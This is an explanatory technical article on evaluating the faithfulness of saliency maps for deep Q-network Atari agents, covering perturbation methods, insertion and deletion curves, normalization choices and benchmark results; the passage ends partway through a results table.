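# Testing whether saliency maps of Atari agents are faithful: insertion and deletion curves, parameter randomization and run-to-run stability

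## What would it mean for a saliency map to be faithful to an Atari agent?

A saliency map gives every pixel of an image a score that is meant to measure how much the pixel mattered to a neural network's output. Researchers usually draw the scores as a colored layer over the image, so that a viewer can see which regions supposedly drove the output. They developed the technique mainly for image classifiers and later applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They have often studied agents that play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. These agents choose their actions based on the pixels of the screen, so a saliency map is an obvious way to investigate what their decisions depend on.

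The procedure that produces a saliency map can go wrong, though. The map may highlight the ball in Breakout because the agent's choice depends on the ball, or merely because the method responds to any small bright object. Telling these cases apart requires specifying what the map should agree with, which depends on what the network computes.

### What a deep Q-network computes

The most basic agent of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN). *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) is the main comparison of saliency methods on such agents. Its networks receive the last four frames of the game, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is converted to grayscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, so the input is 28,224 numbers. The network outputs one number, the Q-value, for each available action.

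A Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action in the current state and follows its policy, its rule for picking actions, from then on. A fully trained agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule by which Q-learning adjusts these estimates:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

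Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The right-hand side includes a Q-value of the next state, which itself depends on a Q-value of the state after that, so rewards many steps ahead affect the Q-value of the present action.

Part of a Q-value belongs to the state and part to the action. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this as $Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$. The state value $V(s)$ is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of the action. For an agent that always takes the best action, $V(s)$ equals the highest Q-value, and the chosen action has an advantage of zero in every state, which leaves nothing to measure. Huber and colleagues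 subtract the plain mean instead:

$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} q(I,a')$$

where $I$ is the stack of frames and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. On this definition an advantage is positive whenever the action is better than average, whether or not it is the best.

In an invented state, four actions have Q-values of 50.2, 50.0, 49.9 and 49.9. The mean is 50.0, so the best action has an advantage of 0.2. Subtracting 49 from all four values makes the agent's expected return far lower but leaves its choice and the advantage of that choice unchanged. A difference this large between states is realistic, since Huber and colleagues observed that their Pac-Man agent assigned Q-values around 1 in some states and around 50 in others.

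### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, also called "fidelity", is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For a saliency map to be faithful, the pixels it marks as important should be the ones the network's output depends on.

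A saliency map can be faithful to the model without looking plausible to a person, or the reverse. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road in the photograph. A map that marks the road is then correct, but it will score worse when compared with a box that a person drew around the car. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and do better at their task, even though the maps are random by design. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' quality judgments, human-made "gold" labels and users' task performance are all unsuitable measures of faithfulness. A person who could tell that a map was faithful by looking at it would already understand the model and would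 not need the map.

The early evidence for saliency maps of game-playing agents came largely from human judgments. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents. One had learned to read "hint pixels" that encoded an expert's move at the top of the screen; the other had random hints and had to learn from the game itself. Without maps, 35.5% of the students picked the second agent as the one with the more robust strategy, and with maps 58.1% did. In the workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the maps "correctly reflect the attention of the agents", but the survey shows only that students read the maps as intended. The hint pixels are better evidence, because the experimenters knew where they had put them and the maps highlighted them. But the agents could also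 use ordinary game objects (in some frames the hint-reading agent's maps marked the ball as well), and nobody knew whether the agents relied on those.

A second example from the same work shows that a map's appearance is weak evidence of its faithfulness. In Pong, when the ball approached the agent's paddle, the map highlighted almost nothing except the paddle, not even the ball. This looks wrong to a person, but Greydanus and colleagues took it to mean that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves, since the game is deterministic, and hardly needed to track the ball. They may be right. However, their network also had a memory, and the method perturbed only the current frame, so the network may have carried over information about the ball's course from earlier frames that the map did not show.

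In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) gave forty club-level chess players fifteen puzzles, with or without a saliency map for the move chosen by the engine Stockfish. The players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map, 72.41% with maps from Puri and colleagues' own method and only 40.84% with maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues. In a second test, three strong players marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles, and Puri and colleagues scored each method by how well its maps recovered the majority's choice. A good result means that a map points people toward the solution, in the first test, or toward the pieces that people consider important, in the second. As Huber and colleagues object, neither result shows whether the engine's evaluation depended on those pieces. An engine can find the experts' move by a calculation that no expert would make,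 and a faithful map of that calculation would then score badly.

A test of faithfulness has to run on the network itself, which is difficult. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about text models, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers must rely on proxies with differing assumptions. For heat maps, Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Atari fits this assumption poorly because a ball's direction depends on its positions in two frames together. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a critic can always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful a map is, for which agent and in which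 states.

### Five ways to perturb a frame

The five saliency methods that Huber and colleagues compared all perturb the input. They replace part of it, run the network again and record how the output changes. Unlike methods that follow gradients through the network or pass relevance scores backward through its layers, they need no access to the network's interior. In the formulas below, $I'$ is the perturbed input, $q(I)$ is the Q-value of the action being explained (usually the one the agent would choose), and $S(\lambda)$ is the saliency of the pixel at position $\lambda$. Each position gets one score that covers all four frames.

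Occlusion Sensitivity, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced in 2014, is the simplest. It slides a square patch of one color, for instance black, across the frame and gives the pixels under the patch the score

$$S(\lambda) = 1 - q(I')$$

The 1 is carried over from classifiers, whose outputs are probabilities. Normalizing the map removes this constant, so the score amounts to $q(I) - q(I')$, the drop in one action's Q-value.

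Noise Sensitivity, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, blurs a small circle around the pixel instead of blacking it out, and it compares the outputs for all actions at once:

$$S(\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'(\lambda)) \rVert^2$$

For a DQN, $\pi(I)$ is the vector of all Q-values. The formula squares the differences, so it treats increases and decreases in a Q-value equally. It also gives a change in the Q-value of an action the agent would never take as much weight as the same change for the chosen action. Greydanus and colleagues preferred blur because a flat patch adds new edges and colors, whereas blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain.

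RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) differs in hiding many regions at random at the same time. Petsiuk and colleagues draw $N$ coarse grids in which each cell stays visible with probability $p$, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image, shift them by a random amount, and multiply the image by each resulting mask $M_i$. The score is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{M_1(\lambda)\,q(M_1 \odot I) + \dots + M_N(\lambda)\,q(M_N \odot I)}{pN}$$

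where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) reads this as the mean output of the network over the masks that keep the pixel. It follows that an irrelevant pixel does not score zero. It scores about the average Q-value of a randomly masked frame, and only the differences between pixels carry information.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the network, in the neighborhood of one input, with a linear model that a person can read. A segmentation algorithm first cuts the frame into superpixels, patches of similar color. The method then deletes random combinations of them and fits one weight per superpixel. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the weights $w$ that minimize

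$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_I(z)\,\bigl(q(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

subject to a limit on how many weights may differ from zero. Here $z$ is a perturbed frame, $z'$ the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are still present, and $\pi_I(z)$ a weight that shrinks as $z$ departs from the original frame (it has nothing to do with the policy). Every pixel then takes the weight of its superpixel, $S(\lambda) = w_k$ for $\lambda$ in superpixel $k$. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear model to find.

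SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), from Puri and colleagues, changes the scoring and leaves the type of perturbation open. It looks at the standing of the chosen action relative to the others. A softmax turns the Q-values into shares that add up to one,

$$P(I,a') = \frac{\exp q(I,a')}{\sum_{a}\exp q(I,a)}, \qquad \Delta p = P(I,a') - P(I',a')$$

so that $\Delta p$ is the share that the chosen action $a'$ loses. A second term checks whether the perturbation has rearranged the remaining actions among themselves:

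$$K = \frac{1}{1 + KL\bigl(P_{rem}(I,a'),\,P_{rem}(I',a')\bigr)}, \qquad S(\lambda) = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

$P_{rem}$ is the softmax over all actions except $a'$, and $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is small when either is small. The 2021 preprint by Huber and colleagues gives $K$ as the divergence itself, which would raise a pixel's saliency for changing the distribution over the other actions. The fraction above appears in the published article and in Puri and colleagues, and it fits the purpose of the method. In Puri and colleagues' chess example, the white queen should not count as a reason for this particular move, because removing it lowers the value of every move about equally. A certain black pawn should not count either, because removing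 it makes a different move attractive.

The invented state from above shows how far these scores diverge. Suppose that hiding some patch has one of three effects on the Q-values 50.2, 50.0, 49.9 and 49.9. (RISE and LIME need many perturbations for one score and so have no column.)

| Effect of hiding the patch | Fall in advantage | Occlusion Sensitivity | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
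| All four Q-values fall by 10 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| The chosen action's Q-value falls by 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| The runner-up's Q-value rises by 0.3 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

The first patch does not change the agent's action, yet it gets by far the highest score from Occlusion Sensitivity and Noise Sensitivity. Each of the other two patches would change the action. Occlusion Sensitivity does not detect the last one at all, because the chosen action's Q-value stays the same. SARFA detects both, although its second term, $K$, has almost no effect at this scale. $K$ is still 0.99 in the last row, and the difference between the two SARFA scores comes from $\Delta p$.

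### The agents and games of the benchmark

Huber and colleagues trained four DQN agents, one each for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using the DQN code in OpenAI Baselines, a public library. The reward was the change in the game's score, rescaled so that the smallest possible reward was 1. They ran two tests on 1,000 states of each game. The first builds insertion curves, which track the network's output as pixels are restored to a blanked-out frame in order of their saliency. The second replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the saliency map changes.

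They picked the games because a DQN plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well and plays Frostbite and Pac-Man badly. Including weak agents is useful because a good agent probably uses the objects a person would point to, so a plausible map of it has a fair chance of being faithful by luck. A faithful map of a weak agent should look wrong to a person. Greydanus and colleagues had found something similar with a different learning algorithm. The maps of their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents highlighted the corridors of the maze but not the ghosts. However, the benchmark has only one agent per game, so it cannot separate the effects of the game from those of the particular network that training happened to produce.

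### Two quantities in one output

A saliency map of an image classifier's probability for "goldfish" only has to account for one quantity. A Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is, so a map can be faithful to the first while being useless for explaining the second. The clearest example is the score display in Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues report that none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked it as relevant, whereas the other methods frequently did. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, and so of the state value, but under the rules a player doesn't need it to decide where to steer next. Both kinds of map may therefore be right, with SARFA's reflecting the value of the action and the others reflecting the value of the state.

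The racing game Enduro shows the same division in a network that estimates the state value and the advantage separately. According to *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021), the state-value part responds to the road ahead, and the advantage part becomes active when a crash is imminent. Greydanus and colleagues drew two maps per frame, one for their agents' policy output and one for the state-value output, and the two often marked very different regions. An ordinary DQN outputs only Q-values, which combine the state value and the advantage. The state value contributes more, because the gaps between actions in the same state are usually tiny, as *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) notes. A perturbation that shifts every Q-value by a few percent will then be much larger than the differences that decide the action, and a map of the raw Q-value will tend to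 be a map of the state value.

Time also complicates faithfulness. A classifier judges each image separately, but an agent's move is one step in a longer course of play, and the reward that justifies it may not be visible in the current frame. Strong Breakout agents, for example, dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces behind the bricks and scores repeatedly. Greydanus and colleagues followed one such agent and found the state-value map nearly blank at first. Twenty frames later, the map marked the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. This shows that the bricks on the left had begun to matter to the network's estimate of future reward, but not whether the agent's next paddle move was part of digging the tunnel or only kept the ball in play.

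## How is an insertion or deletion curve computed for a Q-network?

A saliency map ranks the pixels of a frame by importance. If the map is faithful, hiding the top-ranked pixels should change the network's output more than hiding lower-ranked ones. Insertion and deletion curves are two ways to test this. Both come from image classification, and applying them to a Q-network requires several additional decisions.

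### From classifiers to Atari agents

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided photographs into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and ordered the regions by saliency. They then replaced one region after another with random noise and recorded the classifier's score $f$ for the class it had originally predicted. Their measure is the average fall in that score:

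$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the angle brackets average over all images, and AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve. A good map makes the score fall early, so the area is large. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, because they were not interested in the order of the irrelevant regions. They also replaced regions in random order as a baseline. On one of their three sets of photographs, maps based on gradients did worse than this baseline. Samek and colleagues suspected that the classifier's gradients were uninformative there because these photographs differed from those it was trained on.

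Petsiuk and colleagues continued removing pixels until nothing was left of the image and called this deletion. They added the reverse procedure, insertion, which starts from an image without detail and restores the pixels. For both, they plotted the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels changed and used the area under the curve (AUC) as the map's score. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. On photographs classified by ResNet50, for example, RISE averaged 0.11 for deletion and 0.73 for insertion. Huber and colleagues adapted the insertion procedure to Atari agents.

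### The two procedures step by step

An Atari frame in the benchmark has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixel positions. The insertion curve for one map of one state $I$ takes five steps:

1. Sort the positions from most to least salient for the action $a$ that the map explains.
2. Replace the whole state with black or with random noise, run the network on it and record the output for $a$.
3. Restore the 84 most salient pixels that are still hidden, run the network again and record the output.
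4. Repeat step 3 until the original state is complete, which takes 84 rounds.
5. Plot the 85 recorded outputs against the fraction of pixels restored, and take the area under the curve.

A deletion curve uses the same ranking but starts from the original state. Each round replaces the 84 most salient remaining pixels, until the state is fully perturbed.

If $y_k$ is the output after $k$ rounds and straight lines join the measurements, the area is

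$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{84}\sum_{k=1}^{84}\frac{y_{k-1}+y_k}{2}$$

which is just the average height of the curve. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) uses the plain mean of the outputs after each step instead and leaves out the starting image. With 84 rounds, the two formulas differ by $(y_{84}-y_0)/168$. That amount is the same for every map of a given state, so the choice of formula does not affect which map wins.

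Each round restores 84 pixels, the number in one row of the input. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, did the same for photographs, using 224 rounds of 224 pixels. The order of the pixels within a round does not affect the curve.

The curve depends only on the order of the saliency scores, not on their sizes. A map that puts nearly all its saliency on the ball gets the same AUC as one that spreads it almost evenly over the frame, if both rank the pixels in the same order. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight, so it needs an extra rule to break ties. Huber and colleagues restored the superpixels in order of weight and shuffled the pixels within each.

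### Why the benchmark leaves deletion out

Huber and colleagues left out deletion curves because they felt that deletion was too similar to how perturbation-based maps are made. For example, a black deletion curve begins by blacking out the regions with the highest scores, so its first rounds nearly repeat the measurements behind an Occlusion Sensitivity map made with a black patch. Later rounds hide many patches together, which Occlusion Sensitivity does not do.

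But insertion has a similar problem. RISE builds its maps from frames in which many random regions are black, and these look much like the half-restored frames in the middle of an insertion curve that starts from a black frame. The objection also doesn't apply to gradient-based maps. Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, applied deletion to a double DQN, a variant of the DQN, that played the Atari game Breakout. The thesis compared several gradient-based methods with LIME and RISE by how quickly the agent's performance fell as the most relevant pixels were deleted.

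Leaving out deletion has drawbacks. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for image classifiers because a deletion curve starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas an insertion curve starts from an arbitrary blank image. This advantage is limited to the early rounds, because a complete deletion curve also ends at a blank image, but stopping early, as Samek and colleagues did, preserves it. *Making Sense of Dependence* also reports that deletion favors maps with sharp peaks and insertion favors maps that are more spread out, and it attributes RISE's strong insertion results to this. If the same holds for Atari frames, a benchmark that uses insertion alone gives spread-out maps an advantage.

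The two curves also reveal different mistakes. Let $b$ be the output for the fully perturbed state and $t$ the output for the original state. If every pixel added a fixed amount to the output, the deletion curve would be the insertion curve turned upside down. Its area would be $b+t$ minus the insertion area, so it would add no information.

The two curves give different information only when pixels interact. Suppose a Q-value rises by 4 when either or both of two bonus fruits are visible. A map that ranks one fruit first and the other last gets a perfect insertion curve, because restoring the first fruit restores the full increase. But deleting that fruit has no effect while the other is still on the screen, so the deletion curve stays high and shows that the map ranked the second fruit too low. The direction of the ball in Breakout is the opposite case, if the network infers it from two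 positions of the ball. Deleting either position removes the information, but inserting pixels doesn't restore it until both positions are back. Deletion therefore tests whether the marked pixels are necessary for the output. Insertion tests whether they are sufficient, and the benchmark's results are evidence only about that.

### Black or random pixels

Both procedures need a replacement for the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. They worried that if pixels were inserted onto a blank canvas, the outline of the restored region could act as evidence. For example, a classifier may label an image as a balloon because the restored region is oval. A blurred canvas avoids such sharp edges. Blur works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

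Huber and colleagues computed every insertion curve twice, starting once from a black state and once from uniform random noise with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used both because Tomsett and colleagues had found in 2020 that the choice of replacement strongly affects the scores of saliency maps for image classifiers.

Most Atari games have a nearly black background, so blacking out an object amounts to deleting it from the game. This makes the curve easy to interpret, but the curve then measures only the importance of visible objects. Restoring a pixel that was already black leaves the frame unchanged. An empty corridor may be a good reason for Pac-Man to turn into it, but if the corridor is black, restoring its pixels doesn't raise the curve, and marking them in the map only delays the pixels that could.

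Random noise doesn't have this limitation, since restoring a background pixel removes some noise and may change the output. Samek and colleagues chose noise for a related reason. They wanted a region to count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score, rather than in one specific way. They repeated the replacement ten times to reduce the effect of chance. However, a screen full of noise is unlike anything the agent saw in training.

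Restoring pixels onto a black screen may also create the appearance of an object that isn't there, as with the balloon. The network could respond to a few isolated bright pixels from the edge of a wall as if they were a ball or a shot.

### Q-value or advantage

The class probability is the natural output to record for a classifier, but for other networks the experimenter has to choose what to record. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), for example, applies the curves to networks that find objects in photographs. It replaces the class probability with a measure of how similar the detector's output for the partly hidden image is to the detection being explained.

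For a DQN, the obvious output to record is the Q-value of the action that the map explains. Huber and colleagues track that action for the whole curve, even though the agent might prefer a different one in a half-restored frame. They record both the Q-value $q(I,a)$, which is meant to test how well a map captures the state value, and the advantage $A(I,a)$, which is meant to test how well it captures the choice of action. Computing both needs no extra forward pass, because the network outputs all the Q-values together. With two replacements and two outputs, each map gets four scores.

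The Q-value is an imprecise measure of the state value because it includes the advantage. Averaging the Q-values over all actions would have removed the advantage completely, though the difference is probably small in most states because advantages are usually small.

### Making different states comparable

The benchmark averages the AUC over 1,000 states per game. Because the Pac-Man agent's Q-values differ widely between states, an average of the raw areas would depend mostly on the states with high values. Huber and colleagues considered two ways to rescale the recorded outputs $x$. One divides them by the original output $t$, so every curve ends at 1. The other, adapted from work on image classifiers, uses $(x-b)/(t-b)$, where $b$ is the output at the start of the curve, so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1.

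They compared the rescaling options on 28 variants of Occlusion Sensitivity, which differed in patch size (4 to 10 pixels), color (black or gray) and whether a softmax followed the Q-values. For each variant, they computed insertion curves for 1,000 Pac-Man states with both replacements, and the standard deviation of the 2,000 areas under the curves. They chose the rescaling with the lowest standard deviation. Tomsett and colleagues had suggested a low standard deviation as an early sign of a reliable score. The table gives the lowest and highest standard deviation among the 28 variants.

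| Rescaling | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16–10.17 | 0.84–1.42 |
| $x/t$ | 1.14–2.06 | 1.99–3.78 |
| $(x-b)/(t-b)$ | 10.33–48.56 | 9.45–165.20 |

The final benchmark therefore divides Q-values by $t$ and leaves advantages as they are.

It may seem odd that forcing all curves to run from 0 to 1 produced the largest spread. Huber and colleagues attribute this to states in which the agent gives the fully perturbed input a higher value than the original. Take $b = 5$ and $t = 4$. The formula becomes

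$$\frac{x-5}{4-5} = 5 - x$$

and turns the curve upside down. A map whose first pixels raise the Q-value to 8 gets a value of −3 at that point, while a map whose first pixels lower it to 3 gets a value of 2. The map that should win loses. Classifiers rarely have this problem, because a blank image normally gets a lower probability for the class than the photograph does. With black replacement, the problem affects whole groups of states. A fully black input is the same in every state, so $b$ is a fixed number for each action. If that number is 5, the formula inverts the curve of every state in which the same action has a Q-value below 5.

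Small denominators probably contribute more than inversion to standard deviations as high as 48.56 and 165.20, which inversion alone can hardly explain. If $t$ is 4 and $b$ is 4.1, the formula multiplies every difference by ten and reverses its sign. Small denominators would also explain why dividing by $t$ helped for Q-values but hurt for advantages. The advantage of the best action is often tiny, and dividing by 0.2 makes every value five times larger.

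However, a lower standard deviation does not necessarily mean a more reliable score, because the standard deviation depends on the unit. Dividing every area by ten would also divide the standard deviation by ten, and some of the drop from 5.16 to 1.14 may come from this kind of rescaling. If $t$ is positive, dividing by it does not change which of two maps scores better in a given state. It only changes how much each state counts in the average, and it may replace one kind of outlier with another. For example, if the black screen has a Q-value of 5, the rescaled curve starts at 0.1 in a state with $t = 50$ but at 5 in a state with $t = 1$, so the states with low Q-values have the most influence. Huber and colleagues also made this comparison only on Pac-Man and applied the result to all four games.

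The resulting AUCs have no fixed range, unlike those of classifiers, which lie between 0 and 1. A normalized Q-value AUC above 1 means that the partly restored frames had, on average, a higher Q-value than the original frame. Some AUCs are negative because some agents assign strongly negative Q-values and advantages to the perturbed states.

### A worked example with four regions

An invented Pac-Man state shows why the choice of output matters. The screen has four regions, and the agent has two actions, both with a Q-value of 2 when the screen is black. Restoring the score display adds 6 to both Q-values. Restoring the ghost adds 3 to the first action's Q-value and subtracts 3 from the second's, because the second action leads toward the ghost. Restoring Pac-Man adds 1 to both, and restoring the wall changes neither. The complete state has Q-values of 12 and 6, so the agent chooses the first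 action, which has an advantage of 3.

One saliency map ranks the regions score, ghost, Pac-Man, wall, and another ranks them ghost, score, Pac-Man, wall. Restoring one region per round gives the following curves for the first action.

| Regions restored | Score first: Q-value ÷ 12 | Score first: advantage | Ghost first: Q-value ÷ 12 | Ghost first: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
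| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.42 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 3 | 0.92 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **AUC** | **0.79** | **1.88** | **0.73** | **2.63** |

The formula above gives the AUC, with 4 rounds instead of 84. For the Q-value of the score-first map, the AUC is (0.17/2 + 0.67 + 0.92 + 1 + 1/2) / 4 = 0.79.

The curves differ only after the first round, but this difference is enough to reverse the result. The map that ranks the score display first does better on the Q-value measure, because the display contributes the most to the first action's Q-value. The map that ranks the ghost first does better on the advantage measure, because only the ghost makes one action better than the other. A researcher who reported only the Q-value AUC would conclude that the score-first map is more faithful, and might tell a user that Pac-Man turned left because of the score display.

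The advantage measure also does not depend on the order of the other three regions. Once the ghost is back, the curve stays at 3, so a map that ranked the wall second would get the same 2.63.

A small change to the example shows a limitation of both measures. Suppose the ghost lowers both Q-values by 3, because it threatens Pac-Man whichever way Pac-Man turns. The first action's Q-value in the complete state is now 6. Ranking the regions by the size of their effect gives the order score, ghost, Pac-Man, wall, and a normalized Q-value AUC of 0.96. Ranking the ghost last, after even the wall, which has no effect, raises the AUC to 1.25. A map therefore gets a higher insertion AUC by ranking first the pixels that increase the output, which may not be all the pixels the output depends on.

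Occlusion Sensitivity keeps the sign of a change, so it would rank this ghost last and get the higher score. Noise Sensitivity squares the changes, so it would rank the ghost second (if its blur hid the ghost completely) and get the lower score, even though it correctly marks the ghost as important. Part of any gap between the two methods on insertion curves may therefore come from how they treat the sign.

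## Which saliency methods score best on these curves?

No saliency method scores best on every insertion curve. Huber and colleagues compared methods on four DQN agents in 2022. When the curve starts from a black screen, SARFA usually scores best if the curve tracks the advantage, and Occlusion Sensitivity or LIME scores best if it tracks the Q-value. When the curve starts from random noise, the methods score worse than a map of random values more often than they score better. These results depend heavily on how each method hides pixels.

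### The search for settings

Every method has settings that change its maps, such as the size and color of the patch in Occlusion Sensitivity or the number of masks in RISE. Researchers often adjust these by hand until the maps look reasonable, which favors plausibility. Huber and colleagues instead tested 4,918 combinations of settings and looked for high insertion scores. For each combination, they averaged the AUCs of the black and random curves, separately for Q-values and advantages. They then standardized the two averages to put them on the same scale and added them.

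Doing this on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they used ten. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked states that mattered a lot to the agent's strategy and were not too similar. To check whether ten states were enough, they ranked 28 settings of Occlusion Sensitivity on all 1,000 Pac-Man states and tried to reproduce the ranking with 22 different sets of ten. The ranking from the best set had a Spearman correlation with the full ranking of 0.96 for the action value and 0.95 for the state value, where 1 means an identical order. The Kendall correlations, which compare the order of each pair of settings, were 0.85 and 0.81. Since 28 settings form 378 pairs, roughly 28 pairs were in the wrong order for the action value and 36 for the state value.

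The check covered only Occlusion Sensitivity, and the published scores suggest that its result does not hold for SARFA. In the search, SARFA scored 1.46 with black circles of radius 2 and 0.55 with blurred circles of the same radius. But across all 1,000 Pac-Man states, the blurred version does at least as well. Its two Q-value AUCs average 0.81, against 0.80 for the black version, and its advantage AUCs average 0.68, against 0.48.

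For the final comparison, Huber and colleagues kept the run-time manageable by using the best setting that needed at most three seconds per map on their graphics card, so this comparison did not use the best settings overall either.

| Method | Best search score (time) | Best within 3 s (time) | Setting used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 6.76 (10.94 s) | 2.33 (2.80 s) | black 2 × 2 patch |
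| Noise Sensitivity | 3.08 (5.79 s) | 0.94 (2.62 s) | blurred circle, radius 3 |
| SARFA | 7.03 (12.05 s) | 1.46 (3.00 s) | black circle, radius 2 |
| RISE | 3.21 (5.09 s) | 2.66 (1.54 s) | 1,000 masks, 8 × 8 grid |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 4.35 (10.73 s) | 2.55 (1.71 s) | 1,000 samples |
| LIME, Quickshift | 6.24 (11.38 s) | 4.23 (2.75 s) | 1,500 samples |
| LIME, SLIC | 3.99 (3.13 s) | 3.86 (2.08 s) | 2,000 samples |

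Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC are algorithms that divide the frame into superpixels. The search scores of different methods are not comparable. The scores of all ten Noise Sensitivity settings add up to zero, so they must have been standardized within that method, and each score measures only how far a setting is above or below the method's own average.

The time limit put Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA at the greatest disadvantage. Both did best with black perturbations of the smallest size, which require a separate run of the network for nearly every pixel. Going from size 1 to size 2 cuts the number of positions, and the time, to about a quarter. RISE takes about five seconds with 3,000 masks, and LIME took up to 33.64 seconds with the slowest Felzenszwalb settings. A researcher who needs only a few maps can use the slower settings, and the methods might then rank differently.

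Huber and colleagues also used the same kind of curve to choose the settings and to rank the methods. A high score therefore shows that a method can be tuned to do well on insertion curves, which is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a high score without tuning. Going by the ranges they list, they tried 10 settings for Noise Sensitivity, 20 for SARFA and 40 for Occlusion Sensitivity, which leaves 4,848 for RISE and LIME. With only ten states to fit, a larger search is more likely to find a setting that suits those states by luck. The ten states apparently all came from Pac-Man, so the other three games are the fairer test.

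*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses an extreme form of this tuning for image classifiers, optimizing the maps themselves for the area under insertion and deletion curves. These maps should score well on an insertion benchmark whether or not the area measures faithfulness.

### Scores by measure and game

The table gives the mean insertion AUC over 1,000 states for each game, with the highest value in each row in bold. The last column is the baseline, a map with random pixel values. In the three LIME columns, F, Q and S stand for the segmentation algorithms Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC.

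| Curve | Game | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | LIME F | LIME Q | LIME S | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, black | Pac-Man | 1.23 | 0.15 | **1.7** | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| | Breakout | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 | **0.71** | 0.07 |
| | Frostbite | 0.59 | 0.2 | **1.22** | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| | Space Invaders | 0.28 | 0.26 | **0.59** | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
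| Q-value, black | Pac-Man | **3.08** | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 2.49 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| | Breakout | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | **7.48** | 5.8 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| | Frostbite | **5.65** | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.4 | 2.71 | 5.12 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| | Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.08 | **1.11** | 0.56 |
| Advantage, random | Pac-Man | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | **−0.01** | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
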